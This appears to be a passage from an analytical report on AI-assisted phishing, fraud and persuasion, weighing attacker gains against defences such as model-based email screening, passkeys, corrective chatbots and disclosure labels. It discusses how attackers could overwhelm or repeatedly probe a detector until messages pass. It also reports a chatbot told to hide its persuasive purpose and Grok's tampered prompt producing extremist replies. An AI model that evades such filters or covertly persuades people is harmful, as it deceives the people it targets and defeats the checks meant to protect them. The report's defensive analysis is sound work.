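The service appeared on Telegram in mid-February 2026, and within five weeks attackers had used it to break into accounts at more than 340 organisations in five countries, according to the security company Paubox. Its three subscriptions cost $600, $1,000 and $1,500 and include AI-generated messages, campaign templates and tracking of each target. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA* also describes a campaign on this scale, citing an advisory that Microsoft published in April. Cisco Talos reports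 that Microsoft found AI-personalised messages and much higher success rates than in earlier attacks of this type.

Paubox says EvilTokens drove a 1,380 per cent increase in this type of phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The increase was from a low starting point, and two waves of attacks accounted for more than half of the incidents. The service combined AI-written messages with a convenient way to exploit Microsoft's login system, automated much of the work and sold the package to people who could not have built it. Any of these could have produced most of the growth. Comparing EvilTokens customers who used the AI messages with those who wrote their own would help to separate these effects, but none of these companies reports such a comparison.

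### Rising AI use and rising losses

It is tempting to conclude that AI raises losses because both have increased. The FBI's totals start before ChatGPT, so they allow a simple check:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
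| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so AI can't explain the fastest growth in the table. In dollars, losses grew only slightly faster after 2022, by about $3.5 billion a year compared with $3.1 billion a year from 2020 to 2022. AI may still have contributed, because the pandemic moved much of daily life online in 2020 and 2021, and without chatbots growth might have slowed more sharply afterwards. Cryptocurrency is another possible cause, since more than half of the 2025 losses involved it.

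The number of phishing websites hasn't kept pace with the rise in AI use either. The industry group APWG counted 3.76 million unique phishing sites in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Its quarterly figures add up to about 2.04 million for the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in the first half of 2025. But any number of emails can link to the same site, so these counts don't rule out more messages or more convincing ones.

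The AI share of emails can also rise by the same amount whether the total stays the same or doubles. Suppose fraudsters used to send 1,000 emails a day, all written by people. If they still send 1,000 but models write 510 of them, the AI share is 51 per cent. If people still write 1,000 and models add 1,041, the share is also 51 per cent, but the total roughly doubles. Barracuda could help distinguish these cases by publishing the number of attacks per mailbox alongside the AI share.

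Timing alone also can't show whether chatbots caused a rise in scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of messaging scams that people described on Reddit, found that scams that try to get a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became popular in that period, but ready-made phishing kits also became easier to get, and the researchers could not tell which messages a model had written.

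A better test would compare places or types of fraud where chatbots help a lot with others where they help little. Languages are a good candidate, because a chatbot does more for a fraudster who can't write in the victim's language than for one who already can. Suppose, with invented figures, that losses to foreign fraudsters grow 1.8-fold in a country whose language few of them speak, and 1.5-fold in a similar country where they already wrote fluently. Then:

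estimated effect of chatbots = 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2

This would mean that chatbots had raised losses by 20 per cent more in the first country than in the second. The estimate would understate the effect if chatbots also helped fraudsters in the second country. It would be convincing only if losses in the two countries had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, and if nothing else, such as a new banking rule, had affected losses in only one of them.

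Chatbot outages could provide another test. If the number of new scam messages fell on a day when a popular chatbot was down, that would be evidence that fraudsters depended on it, though the drop would be smaller if some switched to another model. To learn whether generated messages work better than human-written ones, a bank and a messaging company could compare how often each kind led to a transfer when sent by the same gang. They would first have to identify which messages were generated.

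## Whether defenders gain from the same scale and speed

Banks, email providers and fact-checkers can use the same models as fraudsters and propagandists. A model that can write a tailored phishing email for a few cents can read one for less. A chatbot can generate arguments against a false story as well as for it, and an auditor can run thousands of test applications through a hiring model in an afternoon. By this argument, cheap text helps both sides, so it need not increase total harm.

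Blocking only some attempts still helps against attackers who depend on volume. A fraudster lives off the average return on a million emails, so a filter that blocks half of them also halves the income. A propagandist likewise gains little from convincing one reader. The usual objection, that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to stop nearly every attempt, is true of a spy who wants one password from a ministry but less true of these attackers. It also rarely applies to biased hiring, which usually involves no attacker.

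### Models that screen email

Heiding and colleagues tested models on both writing and detecting phishing emails. They gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and used 50 as the threshold for flagging an email.

| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated phishing sent to real people | 51 | 100% | 15% |
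| Generated phishing for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate email | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails, while GPT-4o, a leading model of the same period, missed most of the generated ones. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so it might do worse against an attacker who has taken over a colleague's real account. Even so, it did far better than the commercial filter in Braunschweig, which flagged one email in 3,949.

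The weakest part of the test is that it included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flags 15 per cent of legitimate emails would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 18. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails, of which 10 are phishing. If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the legitimate ones, it raises about 50 false alarms while catching 10 phishing emails, and staff will soon learn to ignore it. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, it raises about one false alarm.

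Screening cost between 0.3 and 0.9 cents per email. Attackers spent about five cents per email, four on the models and one on new web domains, which they need because filters block senders that appear too often. The office in the example still spends at least six times as much as the attackers because it has to check legitimate emails too.

The office should compare that cost with the losses it prevents. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish brings the attacker $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks succeed. At their 54 per cent click rate, 10 phishing emails would bring in about $17, so screening is worthwhile. At the 10 per cent rate from Braunschweig, they would bring in about $3, barely enough to pay for the cheapest screening. Prices have since fallen, and reading 1,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each on OpenAI's cheapest 2026 model would cost about 20 cents. However, GPT-4o's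 results suggest that not every capable model can do the job.

### The fraudster and the spy

A filter with Claude's detection rate lets through 2.75 per cent of phishing emails, so the earlier formula for independent attempts becomes:

chance of at least one click = 1 − (1 − share missed × click rate)^(number of emails)

| Emails sent, with a 10% click rate | No filter | Filter that misses 2.75% |
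|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 24% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 94% |

A spy needs only one email to succeed, so sending 1,000, at a cost of about $50, can overcome even an excellent filter. However, a thousand suspicious emails to one organisation would probably alert somebody.

The same filter could make phishing unprofitable for an ordinary fraudster. It raises the cost of each email that arrives from five cents to $1.82 (5 cents ÷ 0.0275). On average, that email brings in about 32 cents at a 10 per cent click rate and $1.73 at 54 per cent, both less than it costs.

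Both calculations assume that attackers don't adapt. A fraudster with access to the same detector could keep rewriting an email until it passed, and near-copies would probably pass too. If many email providers relied on one model, they would all miss the same messages. Heiding and colleagues also expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, because an organisation has to install the detector, change its policies and persuade staff to trust it.

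### Training staff

Many organisations rely on training employees to recognise phishing, but large field trials have found little benefit. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare provider over eight months. Employees who received training had a failure rate only 1.7 per cent lower than those who didn't. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it. Rozema and Davis (2025) found no detectable effect of training among about 12,500 employees of an American financial technology company.

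The fall in clicks among Hoxhunt's clients doesn't contradict this, because its figures include no untrained employees for comparison.

Heiding and colleagues suggest using models to tailor phishing training, for example by showing each person which kinds of email are most likely to fool them. This would make good use of models' ability to write text at low cost, but they haven't tested it, and it wouldn't help people who close the training page.

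### Defences that ignore the wording

Some measures work equally well against human-written and chatbot-written messages. With a passkey or a physical security key, a person's device holds a separate secret for each website and uses it only at that site's real address. A fake login page at another address gets nothing it can reuse, however convincing the email was. Google began requiring security keys in early 2017, and said in 2018 that none of its 85,000-plus employees had since lost a work account to phishing.

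These logins don't stop EvilTokens, because its victims log in on Microsoft's genuine page, where a passkey works normally. Organisations have to switch off login by code wherever they don't need it. A passkey also doesn't help when an employee pays a false invoice. To prevent that, a company can require staff to confirm any change of bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

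### Varying a campaign and blocking it

Speed can favour the attacker when defenders need to have seen an attack before they can stop it. Oest and colleagues (2020) found that the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to peak. In those 16 hours, the software from the Braunschweig experiment could write 1,280 new emails on one graphics processor.

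New wording gets past a filter that looks for copies of known messages, but the attacker also needs new domains if browsers already block the website the emails link to. Defenders gain more speed from a model that judges each email as it arrives, because it can flag a new attack before anyone has fallen for it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

When correcting a false belief in conversation, a model can answer each believer's own reasons, which no human fact-checker has time to do. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tests why these conversations work by changing one feature at a time. The 2,193 participants, all Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

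| What participants received | Model | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corrective conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 points |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 points |
| Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | GPT-4 | 9.1 points |
| Persuasion without facts or reasoned argument | GPT-4 | 3.8 points |
| Ordinary corrective conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 points |
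| Conversation on an unrelated subject | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 points |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment with GPT-4 could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points, so the other features may still matter. Of the people who thought their theory was probably true before the GPT-5.2 conversation, 23 per cent thought it was probably false afterwards, compared with 1.5 per cent after an unrelated chat.

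The single-message result matters most in practice because one message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, and a platform could show it to many people who would never agree to a long discussion.

The effects also last longer than those of most political persuasion. The reduction in the original 2024 experiments lasted at least two months. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that belief fell by 13.1 points relative to an unrelated chat, and estimates that about half of the immediate change remained after a month. The conversations worked less well on the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs. Among people who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, that view improved by about 7 points.

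A correction does the most good while a rumour is still spreading, but there is less evidence to cite then. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and another run 6 to 8 days after the killing of Charlie Kirk. In each, talking with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with a list of 15 checked facts. In the first experiment, when little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

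Within a week, half of Americans had heard the claim that the assassination attempt on Trump was staged, so even these corrections came late. But answering sooner is risky because the model may get the facts wrong, as it did in 34 conversations in the second experiment, when it told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

A propagandist can use the same method, since models can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they lower it. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues that compared the two, people rated the chatbot promoting their theory as more informative and collaborative than the one arguing against it. Instructing a model to use only accurate claims favours people correcting false beliefs, but a propagandist can choose a model without that instruction.

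### What counts as success

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise this research for defining success as a short-term change in a survey answer. They would also measure whether people check claims, change where they get information, or come to distrust AI. In transcripts from the 2024 experiments, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or grew angry with it, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

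Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may reinforce some people's beliefs. An average can hide this. In the GPT-4 experiment, 474 of the 1,058 people who explained their reaction to a fact-based conversation had not lowered their rating. But an angry reply doesn't show that a belief grew stronger, and Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how often corrections backfire. The follow-ups after one and two months partly address the complaint about short-term measures, though they also rely on self-reported beliefs.

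*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 67 people could judge whether news items were real over a month, sometimes with a chatbot's help. They were 21 per cent more accurate with help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start. The study was small, and participants judged only four new items at a time, so the size of the decline is uncertain. If the decline is real, people who rely on a chatbot to correct them may become easier to fool when they don't consult it.

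### Reaching the people who believe

Participants in the *Just the Facts* experiments signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the sample was not limited to people who wanted their minds changed. But they had agreed to take part in a study, and Rabb and colleagues call people's willingness to talk to the chatbot a central challenge.

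If 100,000 believers in a conspiracy theory saw an advertisement for a corrective chatbot, and responded at the same rate as people did to the political one described earlier, about 880 would have a conversation. About 190 more of them would move from belief to disbelief than after an unrelated chat. Corrections would therefore be limited, as propaganda is, by how few people they reach. Velez and colleagues also found that such conversations rarely arise in ordinary use.

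Defenders have a better opportunity when people choose to ask a chatbot about a rumour, as many users of X do with Grok, because a good answer then reaches them without advertising. The accuracy of ordinary chatbots therefore matters more than the existence of special debunking ones.

### AI labels and disclosure of intent

Another defence is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The article also covers machine-readable marks on generated content, and labels for deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. The duty to label text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

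In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults just before the duty took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. It moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, so the label made no meaningful difference. At least 98 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to AI.

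A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. The warning in the conspiracy experiments, which told people only that the AI would try to persuade them, did not clearly reduce its effect. Perhaps the order to hide the chatbot's purpose put people off, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

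These results concern open conversations with a chatbot. A label might matter more on a post or email whose origin isn't obvious, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A romance fraudster or a covert influence operation will not add a label anyway. Disclosure rules mainly restrain organisations that want to stay within the law, and a disclosure of intent is reliable only if the organisation that writes it is honest.

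### Correcting a bias once for everyone

The argument that defenders gain from the same scale and speed is strongest for bias, because one shared model is much easier to examine than thousands of recruiters. If a profile takes 500 tokens, running all 24,024 pairs from the hiring test by Gao and colleagues through OpenAI's cheapest model would cost about $5. The comparable field experiment on human employers required tens of thousands of applications to real jobs.

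The correction is also easier to deliver. To change how 10,000 recruiters judge applicants, somebody has to reach each of them, and they may forget or ignore the advice. A developer can change one model, and every employer that uses it gets the new version.

However, an audit covers only the version and setting the auditor tested. Employers configure the same tool differently, and a bias may not appear until the prompt includes realistic details about the job. The developer may also keep its test results secret, as Workday has been allowed to do. Every update makes the last audit a little less reliable, so auditors need to repeat their tests after each one.

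### Grok's altered instructions

Central control also lets one bad change reach everyone. Companies usually give a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the software adds to every conversation. Editing a few sentences of this prompt takes minutes and requires no new training.

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for the version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X, which led to the "white genocide" replies described earlier. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review process. It corrected the instructions within a day, promised to publish them, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

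Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed a faulty update, which for 16 hours had left Grok open to copying extremist posts by X users. Some of the update's instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

A newspaper owner couldn't have changed what thousands of journalists wrote, or reversed the change, as quickly. But the correction fixed only Grok's later answers and didn't reach people who had already read the earlier ones. Both failures were crude enough for users to notice within hours. A slight bias in answers about one candidate could last much longer, and published instructions wouldn't reveal it if the developer had trained it into the model's weights.

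Developers can limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve each change, running a fixed set of test questions before release, and releasing the new version to a small share of users first. If the faulty July update had gone to 1 per cent of users, about a hundredth as many people would have been exposed to it in those 16 hours. The same precaution would also delay a good correction, leaving the other 99 per cent of users on the biased version while the developer checked the new one.
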